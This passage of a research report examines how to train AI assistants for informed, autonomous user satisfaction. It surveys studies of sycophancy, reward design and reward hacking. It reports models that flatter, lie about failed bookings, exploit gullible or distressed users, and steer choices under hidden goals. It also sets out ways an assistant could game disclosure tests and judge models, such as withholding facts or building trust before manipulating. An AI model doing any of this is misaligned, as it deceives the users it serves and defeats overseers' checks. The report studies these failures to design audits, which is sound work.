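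Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try all three versions, unlabelled, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people said that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that its advice was the most useful. A developer who looked only at the choices would conclude that users want flattery, and would miss that those who chose the sycophantic version did not think they were getting better advice.

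### A trial that did disclose

The most recent of these trials came close to including a disclosure test. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with an assistant for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the assistant had a memory of earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, the assistant had sometimes intensified emotions in conversations, so the researchers instructed every version not to do this.

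How close people felt to the assistant and how competent they thought it was depended more on repeated use than on whether it had any information about them. Personalisation did affect how much they disclosed and how receptive they were to advice. Using the assistant also affected how willing people said they were to seek advice from other people, which fits what Ibrahim and colleagues found over three weeks.

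Akbulut and colleagues asked participants whether they regretted what they had told the assistant, which is a first step toward testing whether they accepted how it had influenced them. After the study, the researchers told participants which version they had used and why, and offered to delete their data. They did this for ethical reasons, but it is also much of what a disclosure test requires. If the researchers had then repeated the question about regret and asked how satisfied participants were with their relationships, they could have seen whether the answers changed once participants knew how the assistant had been using what they told it.

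## Building the conditions into training

None of these trials used its measurements to train the assistant. The simplest reward for such training would be how the user feels at the end of a conversation, which researchers at Tencent have tried.

### Rewarding how the user feels

In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on conversations with simulated users. A larger model played each user from a script that included a personality, a situation and a hidden intention. After each of the assistant's replies, the larger model updated the user's emotion score, which ranged from 0 to 100. The final score, divided by 100, was the reward. The assistant's instructions were to make a friend feel better or become closer to them.

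In tests with simulated users, the average final score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended below 10 fell from 76% to 9%. The assistant praised and empathised much more often as training went on, but rarely gave advice or analysed the user's problem. On a scale from −5 (focused on solutions) to +5 (focused on empathy), it moved from −4.5 to about +4.

Wang and colleagues describe this as progress from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, which is partly fair. The untrained model's advice made simulated users feel worse, whereas the best trained version's occasional advice made them feel better. A model that graded the conversations also rated the trained versions' suggestions higher. But the reward never depended on whether the user had good reason to feel better, so the assistant that soothed the bookkeeper could have earned the maximum reward. The "verifiable"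 in the method's name means that someone could inspect the reasoning steps behind each change in the score. Those steps couldn't show whether the comfort was justified, because a simulated user has no real employer who could turn out to think poorly of her.

### Three ways to add the conditions

Suppose a developer has two scores from 0 to 1 for each user, one for how well informed her satisfaction is and one for how far her standards are her own. The developer could multiply her gain in satisfaction by both:

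reward = gain × information score × autonomy score.

If an assistant raises a user's score on the Satisfaction with Life Scale by 8 points and both conditions are fully met, the reward is 8. If the user's information score is 0.25 instead, the reward is 2.

Multiplication lets a large gain make up for a poor score. An assistant that raises satisfaction by 8 points with an information score of 0.5 gets a reward of 4, which is more than an entirely truthful assistant gets for raising it by 3. Multiplication also penalizes a false alarm less than an unwelcome truth. If a true fact lowers the bookkeeper's satisfaction by 4, the reward is −4, but if a false alarm does the same and her information score is 0.25, the reward is only −1. This repeats the problem of Frank, whose misery seemed to count for less because it rested on a mistake. The developer could fix this second problem by applying the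 scores only to gains.

Another method is to set each condition as a constraint, for example by ruling out any assistant whose information score is below 0.8. That would exclude the half-truthful assistant however pleased its users were. But training often enforces a constraint by subtracting a penalty for breaking it, and a model that breaks the constraint can still get the highest score. The half-truthful assistant misses the threshold by 0.3. If the penalty is 10 times the shortfall, it scores 8 − 3 = 5, which is still more than the truthful assistant scores. The penalty has to exceed about 17 times the shortfall before the truthful assistant scores higher, and the developer may not know that in advance.

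The third method replaces the user's rating with one from an informed evaluator. The reward is then the change in S(K*, V), the rating the user would give her life if she knew every relevant fact. This method handles bad news better. If her employer is about to close, her informed rating is already low and telling her doesn't lower it further, so the assistant loses no reward by being frank and gains some if she then finds another job. However, it is hard to find an evaluator who knows the facts.

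### Feedback in hindsight

One answer is to delay feedback until some of the facts are known. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback given after a purchase. The assistant could see the features of three products. The customer needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about it. Another model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer and simulated what happened next.

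A customer who gives feedback immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant has just influenced her prediction. When assistants were trained on this immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose while the value they got from their purchases fell. One such assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. An assistant trained on hindsight feedback, which customers gave after learning something about the outcome, admitted that none of the products had the feature. Liang and colleagues argue that the simulated outcomes need not be accurate, because the assistant cannot improve an outcome by exaggerating as long as the simulation does not depend on what it said.

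They then tested the two kinds of assistant on 200 people. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirement, and rated it again.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
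| Regret | 64% | 23% |

Buying nothing had a value of 0, so people advised by the first assistant did worse on average than if they had made no purchase. The immediate ratings did not reflect this.

The second rating is a small disclosure test, and the results are good evidence that such a test can be used in training. Some of the benefit carried over to unrelated benchmarks. On one that measures resistance to made-up facts, the original model scored 0.44, the version trained on immediate feedback scored 0.43, and the hindsight version scored 0.50. Sycophancy scores improved only slightly.

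But this kind of hindsight only partly meets the information condition. People who bought nothing learned nothing further, so an assistant that wrongly talked them out of a suitable product would not have been blamed. The bookkeeper who stays in her job likewise never finds out what she would have earned elsewhere. Liang and colleagues also say that longer chains of cause and effect would need more adaptive simulations.

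The method does not address the autonomy condition. The researchers told each participant what to want, so no assistant could persuade them that 8K resolution didn't matter. Outside the experiment, an assistant with no suitable television to sell could persuade a customer of this, and the customer would be satisfied both at the time and in hindsight.

### When the person giving the rating can change

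The usual mathematical model of such training is a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action a in state s, moves to a new state s′ and receives a reward R(s, a, s′). The goal of training is to find the policy, or way of choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. The reward function R stays the same throughout, so the model cannot represent a user who changes her mind.

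Carroll and colleagues add the user's changing outlook. They write θ for everything about her that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ. The probability of what comes next is

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change both the world and the person judging it. They call this a dynamic reward Markov decision process. Because θ includes beliefs as well as preferences, it combines what this report has written separately as K and V.

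In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he was or, if he has already converted, lets him recover. Before converting, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at 10. After converting, he rates being shown more at 100 and being left alone at −100.

Suppose the system adds up the rewards that Bob gives at the time, over H steps. If it always shows him the theories, the first step earns −100 and each later step earns 100, a total of

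−100 + 100(H − 1).

If it always leaves Bob alone, the total over H steps is 10H. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three steps, converting him scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 30, and over ten steps the totals are 800 and 100. Converting him scores higher over longer runs because his objection counts only once, while his later approval counts at every step.

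Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a system can permanently change a person's reward function. If the best average reward after the change is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon the system always has an incentive to make the change. A developer might therefore prefer a short horizon, but that can leave out the later harm from other kinds of influence. For example, clickbait increases the system's reward if only the next click counts, but not once the reward also depends on what disappointed readers do later.

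This is awkward for anyone hoping to train an assistant on follow-up ratings. Waiting six months to collect ratings exposes bad advice, but it also gives the assistant that discouraged the bookkeeper time to make up for any early annoyance.

### Eight objectives

Changing the horizon leaves open which version of the person should judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers, and two more characters help show how they differ. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he does nothing about it. His assistant could push him to become one, but he would then hate it. Diana, tired and scrolling on her couch, doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad it did and wants more nudges.

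The table gives the best policy under each objective, assuming that Bob starts unconverted and Diana starts tired.

| Objective | Whose standards count | Bob | Derek | Diana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converted | Left alone | Nudged |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Converted | Pushed into poetry | Nudged |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Left on the couch |
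| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Left on the couch |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Left alone | Left alone | Left on the couch |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, counting only the next step | Left alone | Pushed into poetry | Left on the couch |
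| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Left alone | Left alone | Left on the couch |

Final reward resembles a version of the autonomy condition that counts standards as a person's own if she ends up approving of them. This objective leaves a system free to bring about that approval by any means. In Derek's case, the best policy pushes him to write until the last step and then stops, so that he longs to be a poet again when he gives the final verdict. Carroll and colleagues think ordinary training on human preferences is similar to this objective, because people judge an answer after it has affected them.

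Initial reward is closer to Christman's original test, since it uses the person's standards from before the influence. It handles the discouraging assistant well, because the bookkeeper's job still rates 5 by her old standards and changing her mind about it earns no reward. But the open reframing, which she agreed to, earns no reward either. Christman's test would allow the reframing because it depends on whether the earlier person would have resisted the process, whereas initial reward depends only on what she would think of the result. A system trained on initial reward may also try to stop her from changing her mind, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in.

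Natural shifts reward uses as its baseline the standards that people would develop without an assistant. It therefore allows for ordinary growing up but does not reward a therapist for helping someone develop better standards than they would have alone. The constrained version also forbids the system to affect how standards develop, which leaves inaction as the only acceptable policy in most of the examples. Myopic reward removes the incentive to change Bob for the sake of later reward, but if someone else has already converted him to conspiracy theories, the system will keep showing them to him.

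Privileged reward can come closest to authenticity, because a designer could choose the person's own standards and apply them with full information. Carroll and colleagues mention a version of the full-information part, in which the system judges every step as the person would if her beliefs were correct. But the autonomy condition was supposed to help identify which standards are her own, and with this objective the designer has to know that before training starts.

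ParetoUD is the most cautious. It permits a policy only if every version of the person would find it at least as good as inaction, and then selects one that no other permitted policy improves on. It might allow an assistant to help the bookkeeper find a better job. But if she could come to value a quiet life above everything, that version of her might rate the new job as worse than inaction and block it. Even versions that only manipulation could produce have a veto. In Bob's case, the unconverted Bob vetoes any policy that ever shows him the theories, which leaves only inaction.

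Carroll and colleagues admit that their reward functions evaluate actions and states but cannot explicitly evaluate a move from one reward function to another. This limitation matters here because process endorsement is an evaluation of such a move.

### The same numbers for Bob and Diana

The results for Bob and Diana match in every row of the table because Carroll and colleagues gave the two stories the same structure. The tired Diana gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone, and the energised Diana gives 100 and −100. Yet many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, which no rule that uses only these numbers can do.

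The numbers may leave out what makes the cases different. Perhaps Diana installed the trainer because she knew she would resist it, while Bob has started to believe things that are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might separate the cases, but they doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from people and turn it into rewards. The two authenticity conditions at least suggest that a developer could check whether the change in outlook depends on false beliefs and whether the person agreed to it beforehand. These checks need information from outside the ratings, even if the ratings are collected over a long period.

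### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to supply the missing structure. They think ParetoUD is so cautious that it would often recommend doing nothing. They propose a system that maximises its best estimate of the person's wellbeing, but only through policies that satisfy constraints on how it changes her.

Their model separates beliefs, b, from preferences, θ. Preferences come in layers, from passing wants through practical goals to a sense of identity and lasting values. It also separates the assistant's actions from the design of the interaction, such as how an app frames a choice, so that designers remain responsible for their part. Write τ for everything that happens from the start to a final time T. There are five constraints:

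- *Inner coherence.* The layers should not conflict too much. If D_coh measures their disagreement at each time and γ, which is at most 1, gives later conflict less weight, then Σ γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh, where s_t is the situation the person is in.
- *Reflective endorsement.* The person should not regret what happened. If D_refl measures her dissatisfaction when she looks back with her final preferences, then D_refl(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε_refl.
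- *Bounded influence.* The assistant should not shift her preferences too far. If Δ(t) is the distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and under some baseline, then Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every time.
- *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors that affect her preferences should not grow. For each such belief, the expected error at time t + 1 must be no larger than the error at time t.
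- *Empowerment under uncertainty.* The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should preserve her options. Kanwal and Tran give no formula for this one.

Epistemic integrity is a weak form of the information condition. It rules out the false promise of a promotion, but it requires only that the bookkeeper's errors do not get worse, so an assistant could leave her with the mistaken belief that other firms pay no better. Kanwal and Tran say a system may help correct errors where reliable evidence exists, but they do not require it to.

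Reflective endorsement should serve as the autonomy condition, but it depends on the final preferences, θ_T. The discouraged bookkeeper ends up content and would change nothing, so her dissatisfaction is zero and the assistant passes. An assistant that helped her retrain could score worse, because her new ambitions might make her wish it had pushed her a year earlier, which counts as dissatisfaction.

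Inner coherence has a similar bias. A bookkeeper who wants to retrain but also wants her evenings free has two layers in conflict. Encouraging her to study sharpens the conflict for a while, whereas talking her out of retraining ends it.

Only bounded influence is left to stop the discouraging assistant. Suppose the importance she gives to interesting work would stay at 8 out of 10 without the assistant but falls by 1 point a month with it. After six months, the monthly gaps between the two ratings are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which add up to 21. A limit of B = 10 would rule this out. It would also rule out the open reframing if that changed her by the same amount, because the formula measures only the size of the change, not whether she wanted it.

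The second half of this constraint also does not work as intended. Kanwal and Tran mean δ_max to limit the speed of change, but Δ(t) is her total distance from the baseline at time t. In the example, Δ(t) reaches 6 although she never moves by more than 1 point in a month. Limiting speed would require a bound on the change in Δ from one month to the next.

They acknowledge that reflective endorsement could cover a period of time instead of a final moment. A more useful repair would be to ask her about the process before and after it, as in the study design described earlier. The open reframing would pass, and the discouraging remarks would fail unless she had agreed to something like them.

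Someone also has to choose the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational assistant it might be a human tutor. They accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They present the whole framework as a sketch, and nobody can train an assistant on it without first deciding how to measure each distance and how much of it to allow.

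### An optional wellbeing mode

More practically, Anderson and colleagues propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and evaluates for long-term wellbeing. Users would choose whether to turn it on and which role the assistant takes: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them.

Anderson and colleagues give the example of a user who keeps asking whether someone is losing interest in him. Each time, the assistant says the other person is probably just busy. No single answer is unreasonable, but over several weeks the answers help him avoid facing the situation. They describe three kinds of training signal that could detect this pattern, in order of cost.

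The method that takes the fewest resources scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing. These include helping the user tolerate uncertainty, inviting him to consider the other person's view, and offering support without endorsing his interpretation. Researchers would still have to check whether these features lead to better outcomes.

Another signal, which takes more resources to produce, comes from a model that reads part of a conversation and predicts the eventual outcome. This gives the assistant feedback at every step instead of only once, weeks later. A known method adds such intermediate rewards without changing which policy is best, but it cannot correct a badly chosen outcome. If the chosen outcome is contentment six months later, the model will correctly predict success for the discouraging assistant.

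The most demanding signal to collect compares whole histories, which requires people to report back over time, and ranks higher those that end in less regret or more clarity. Judged on regret alone, the thoroughly discouraged bookkeeper would again count as a success. Anderson and colleagues also want to measure progress towards people's goals, which helps so long as the developer uses the goals the bookkeeper stated at the beginning. They would train on several targets at once and put explicit limits on failures such as manipulation and unjustified agreement.

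Anderson and colleagues answer a possible charge of paternalism by pointing out that users choose the mode, can overrule the assistant or leave the mode at any time, and receive a short explanation whenever it disagrees with them. They concede that default settings and labels still steer people, and want someone to audit those too. Choosing a coach is also useful evidence for the autonomy condition. A person who asks for a coach after reading what the coach will do has agreed in advance to be challenged, but she has agreed to have her expectations lowered only if the description mentions it.

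But an optional mode protects only the people who choose it. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, over half the participants preferred to keep using the flattering assistant, and many of them might never turn on a mode that argues with them.

The other serious objection is privacy, since measuring long-term outcomes could turn into surveillance. Anderson and colleagues answer that providers should collect as little as possible, only from people who agree, and that the current alternative, training on engagement, also affects people's lives without anyone checking how. That is a good reply for a short questionnaire about regret, but it is less convincing for the information condition, because finding out whether the bookkeeper's contentment depends on a mistake means learning about her salary, her employer and perhaps her marriage. A provider that respects her privacy can often ask only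 how she feels about the facts she already knows.

### Written principles

A developer can also describe good influence in words and train the model to follow the description. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training.

Its treatment of dependence comes close to the autonomy condition. Claude may let people rely on it in ways they "would endorse on reflection". If a user doesn't want to learn how to write a piece of code, Claude can write it for him, but the case is different if he has said he wants to improve his skills. Claude can give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while showing that it cares about her having other support in her life.

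The proviso about what a person has said is important. The bookkeeper told her assistant that she wanted to retrain, so an assistant following this principle should give weight to that aim even after she stops mentioning it. Reflective endorsement in Kanwal and Tran's sense would depend only on her views after she had changed.

The constitution also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. This is like a disclosure test that the assistant applies to itself before speaking. It should catch an assistant that is warm only because warmth raises its score, but it may miss one that sincerely regards ambition as a mistake, since that assistant would be comfortable explaining what it was doing. The bookkeeper might still object, and process endorsement depends on her reaction.

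Verbal descriptions can also distinguish cases that ratings cannot. Askell and colleagues describe flattery, manipulation and encouraging isolation as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. A model that had learned these ideas could treat Bob and Diana differently even though their ratings are the same. But the model would have to judge what a person would endorse on reflection, usually from a single conversation and without asking her.

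How well this works depends on whether training on such principles carries over to situations the developer did not foresee. Askell and colleagues believe that explained values and good judgment generalise better than unexplained rules. They worry, for example, that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when that doesn't serve the person, might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about that person. This argument is more a reason for their approach than a test of it. The improvement that Liang and colleagues found on unrelated benchmarks came from rewarding outcomes, so it doesn't show whether training on principles carries over either.

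Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million conversations from the month before Anthropic published this version. In some of them, Claude confirmed delusions or gave confident moral verdicts on people it had never met. Repeating that study on later models would show whether such behaviour has become rarer.

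## How a model can learn to pass the test without helping

A developer who tries to reward an assistant for authentic satisfaction ends up rewarding whatever raises the measured score. Helping people is one way to raise it, but there may be easier ones. When a model raises its reward without doing what its developer wanted, researchers call it reward hacking. Experiments with simpler feedback, such as thumbs-up ratings, show how this happens and how hard it can be to notice.

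### Training on simulated thumbs-up

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model to please simulated users. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already safety-trained. Other models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model on both. They repeated this until ratings stopped rising. They ran the experiment in four settings.

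| Setting | The user's situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Wants to keep up a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit and leave out its consequences |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Claim that the booking succeeded |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Play down the risks so that the user tries it |
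| Politics | Reveals a political view while asking a question | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the model for encouraging harmful habits. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy-style setting more realistic by making most users independent and sensible in their ratings, and only a few gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were gullible or dependent, the model still learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

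The model could see a short profile of each user, but it could identify the easily influenced users even when the profile didn't mention gullibility. In one variation, the only difference was that the easily influenced users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to use colour to tell them apart, and learned to do this faster. In another, half the users were easily influenced, but their opening messages didn't show it. The model had to work out who they were during the conversation, and it behaved harmfully in 75% of its conversations with easily influenced users and 20% of its conversations with the others.

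Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this by mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data. In the therapy-style setting this barely helped, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a harmful model looked safer. The model could probably distinguish the safety examples from the conversations that earned good ratings, and learned a different response to each.

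They also used another model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge to discard harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the therapy-style and political settings, the judge caught most of the blatant cases, but the trained model could still learn harmful behaviour from borderline ones. In the booking setting, the filtering stopped the trained model from lying about failed bookings, so it learned to talk people out of booking at all, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. The judge often let this through, although it had been told that users could not see the failed booking.

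These results are weaker evidence of how common the problem would be among real people. The booking tool failed every time, and the researchers told the model playing easily influenced users to reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges because training became unstable over longer ones. However, the same harms appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, and the argument holds even if only a small minority of users are easily influenced.

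### What later work found

Training on feedback from real users has since produced a milder version of the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's assistant partly to attract the heart emoji users can leave on its messages. The version trained most strongly for hearts received 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. It became more cheerful and said goodbye too often. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.7% to 2.8%, because people tend to leave a heart as they end a conversation.

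Needless goodbyes are fairly harmless, but the number of hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery can do more damage. Han and colleagues did not check whether the model treated a minority of users worse than the rest.

Models can also target vulnerable people without any further training. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, gave 15 models a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option the model would not otherwise have recommended. Twelve used a customer's distress or shortage of money as a reason to take that option. For example, one told an airline customer who was short of money to choose a $150 voucher over a $420 refund. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the instruction, so this behaviour isn't inevitable. Jiang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which advisers with a hidden objective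 raised the odds of people choosing the worse option at least fivefold, yet were still rated as helpful.

### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. The company's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly users. If 2% of them were as easily influenced as the simulated minority, that would be 10 million people.

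According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update did well in automated tests of its behaviour before its release, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well. The company later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such problems even when trial results look good.

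This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it doesn't separate the effect of the new reward from that of the other changes. Whatever the cause, the trial could not have caught the problem, because it measured whether people liked the model, and the model was unusually good at getting people to like it. A disclosure test might have caught the flattery, since someone who learns that the model praises every business plan may think less of her own plan. The test would have been less useful for people whose anger the model had fuelled, because they were not content to begin with.

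### Gaming the information condition

An assistant can pass the information condition by telling people the truth, but also by influencing which facts they hear during the test.

Researchers would base their list of facts partly on what a user says matters to her and partly on her conversations. If the assistant changes the subject whenever the bookkeeper mentions pay, neither source will contain much about pay. Nobody then tells her what other firms offer, and her rating stays the same. The booking model similarly discouraged people from booking, since a booking that nobody attempts cannot fail. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a related form of sycophancy, in which a model suppresses evidence against a user's beliefs without openly agreeing with them.

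There is some evidence that an assistant can improve a measure by getting people to say less. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*. In simulated conversations, they selected whichever of four answers seemed most likely to make the user agree with the chatbot. The rate of distress signs fell by 2.9 percentage points, but users' messages also became shorter. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the users were disclosing less rather than feeling better.

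To detect this, researchers could ask an outsider who has not seen the conversations to prepare a second list of facts, using only the user's first questionnaire and independent sources such as salary surveys. If ratings fall further with the outsider's list than with the usual one, the assistant has probably been keeping facts out of the usual list.

An assistant can also pass by making the user indifferent to the facts. Suppose it lets the bookkeeper believe that her pay is normal, then spends months persuading her that money is unimportant. When she learns that other firms pay a third more, she doesn't mind. Her satisfaction now counts as informed, even though the false belief kept her in the job while she still cared about pay. The assistant might also prepare her for the test by mentioning the pay gap and explaining why it needn't bother her.

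This would show in how she responds to facts she once said were important. If news of the pay gap lowers the scores of similar people in the control group by 4 points but leaves hers unchanged, something has altered how much she cares. She may have thought it over and changed her mind for good reasons, so the difference is only a reason to check more closely whether her standards are her own.

### Gaming the autonomy condition

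People may accept how they came to hold their standards only because they trust whoever influenced them, as the case of Hawkins's trusting daughter showed. An assistant could therefore prepare for the test by earning the bookkeeper's trust. It could remember her birthday, give good advice on small matters, and start lowering her expectations only after several months. When the researchers explained what it did, she would say that it had her interests at heart.

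*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for the process by which a system works its own objectives into its users' preferences over a long period. The system then appears to serve wishes that it shaped itself.

If endorsement comes from trust alone, it should depend little on what the person is endorsing. Researchers could ask the bookkeeper how she would feel about different methods the assistant might have used, including some she rejected at the start, such as hiding job advertisements from her. If she would forgive all of them, her answers reflect her relationship with the assistant rather than her view of the methods. The researchers could also ask her again after she has spent several weeks without the assistant.

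Comparing her answers with the standards and limits she stated at the start is a better safeguard, but only if those standards and limits stay fixed as the baseline. If the developer updates her stated standards every month, a slow decline never shows up as a large change. The assistant might also get her consent to something vague, such as "looking at work differently", before she knows what that involves. Small changes that nearly all go in one direction would be a warning sign, as would people being surprised to learn what they had agreed to.

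Her original answers should not be binding either. As the comparison of eight training objectives showed, a system that can only serve people's earlier standards may prevent changes they would welcome. If she departs from those answers, someone should examine the conversations before the developer rewards the change.

### Satisfying the judge

Training an assistant requires too many scores to run a six-month disclosure test for each one. A developer would probably train a judge model to read a conversation and predict whether the user's satisfaction would survive the test. The assistant then only has to satisfy the judge. It could mention the pay gap once in the middle of a long, comforting message, or end every piece of advice by telling the user the decision is hers.

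This is a serious risk because current judges are easy to mislead. Jiang and colleagues tested whether models could recognise messages that exploited a customer's vulnerability. Judges without special training averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training data.

A judge that looks for manipulative tactics may also fail to detect whether they work. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures the use of these tactics and their success separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. According to Jiang and colleagues, a study of 10,101 people found that how readily a model tries to manipulate people doesn't reliably predict how well it succeeds.

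A model that has learned to please its judge should do worse on measures it was not trained to improve. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a chatbot that Meta trained to be engaging on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model ranked the twelfth version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time in conversations from ordinary users, but only 43.7% of the time in conversations from internal testers. When real users tried the twelfth version for a week, one measure of engagement hardly changed and the other fell by 2.9%.

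Tests can also disagree for less suspicious reasons. Anthropic reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower for sycophancy than an earlier model when another model played the user and a third graded the conversation. But when the company had them continue real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic, they corrected course only 10–37% of the time. The second test is harder because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said. Some of the conversations also may not have needed correcting. Anthropic attributes the low figures partly to a trade-off between warmth and pushback. A developer who published only the first result would still give too favourable an impression.

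### How an average hides two users

The targeting that Williams and colleagues found would be hard to see in an average. As an illustration, suppose that an assistant has 100 users. It helps 98 of them, who each gain 2 points of authentic satisfaction on the Satisfaction with Life Scale. It misleads the other two, who each gain 12 points that disappear when they learn the facts. The average gain is

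(98 × 2 + 2 × 12) / 100 = 2.20

before disclosure and 1.96 afterwards. About 89% of the gain survives, which sounds like a good result. Individual scores often change by 2 or 3 points by chance, so the average for 100 people could easily move by 0.24 even if the assistant had misled nobody.

The table compares this assistant with an honest one that gives all 100 users 2 authentic points. The last column shows the results if the disclosure misses a quarter of the false gain, perhaps because the researchers left out a fact.

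| Assistant | Gain before disclosure | Gain after full disclosure | Gain after incomplete disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Misleads two users | 2.20 | 1.96 | 2.02 |

A developer who rewards satisfaction measured before disclosure will favour the assistant that misleads people. Rewarding satisfaction measured after disclosure favours the honest one, but only by 0.04 points, and detecting a difference that small reliably would take tens of thousands of users. If the disclosure misses more than a sixth of the false gain, the misleading assistant scores higher again.

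The two users are much easier to find if researchers report the largest falls as well as the average. Among 100 people whose satisfaction had not really changed, the two largest falls would average around 6 points by chance, so a pair of 12-point falls would stand out. The researchers should compare the largest falls with those in the control group.

Comparing groups chosen in advance, such as older and younger users, would be less effective because the relevant trait might be as arbitrary as a liking for red. The sample also has to be large enough. If 2% of users are affected, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing them all, and researchers need about 150 people for a 95% chance of including at least one.

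### Using the test as an audit

The ways of gaming the test all depend on training the assistant to pass it. A developer could instead train the assistant another way and use the test only to decide whether to release it. The assistant would then have no particular tendency to avoid the subject of pay or to build trust before a disclosure. It might still do either if its actual reward encouraged it, but the test would be much more likely to reveal this.

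An audit also gives outsiders less opportunity to interfere. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can lead a model to give false information to all its users. If disclosure results were used in training, people with something to sell might try to influence the results too.

Someone independent of the assistant should choose the facts and describe the assistant's methods, because its own account would be unreliable. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model reason in private before answering, it nearly always justified encouraging harmful habits by appealing to the user's wellbeing.

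An independent judge is not enough if it knows only what the user knows. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small customer-service models on conversations approved by a separate, fixed judge that the models could not change. The judge correctly read simulated customers' reactions, but the customers could not see whether the model had changed their bookings. In 80% of the conversations the judge approved, the model had failed and the customer had thanked it. After a month, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. The bookkeeper's gratitude would be equally uninformative if she didn't know what other firms paid, so an auditor has to find that out independently.

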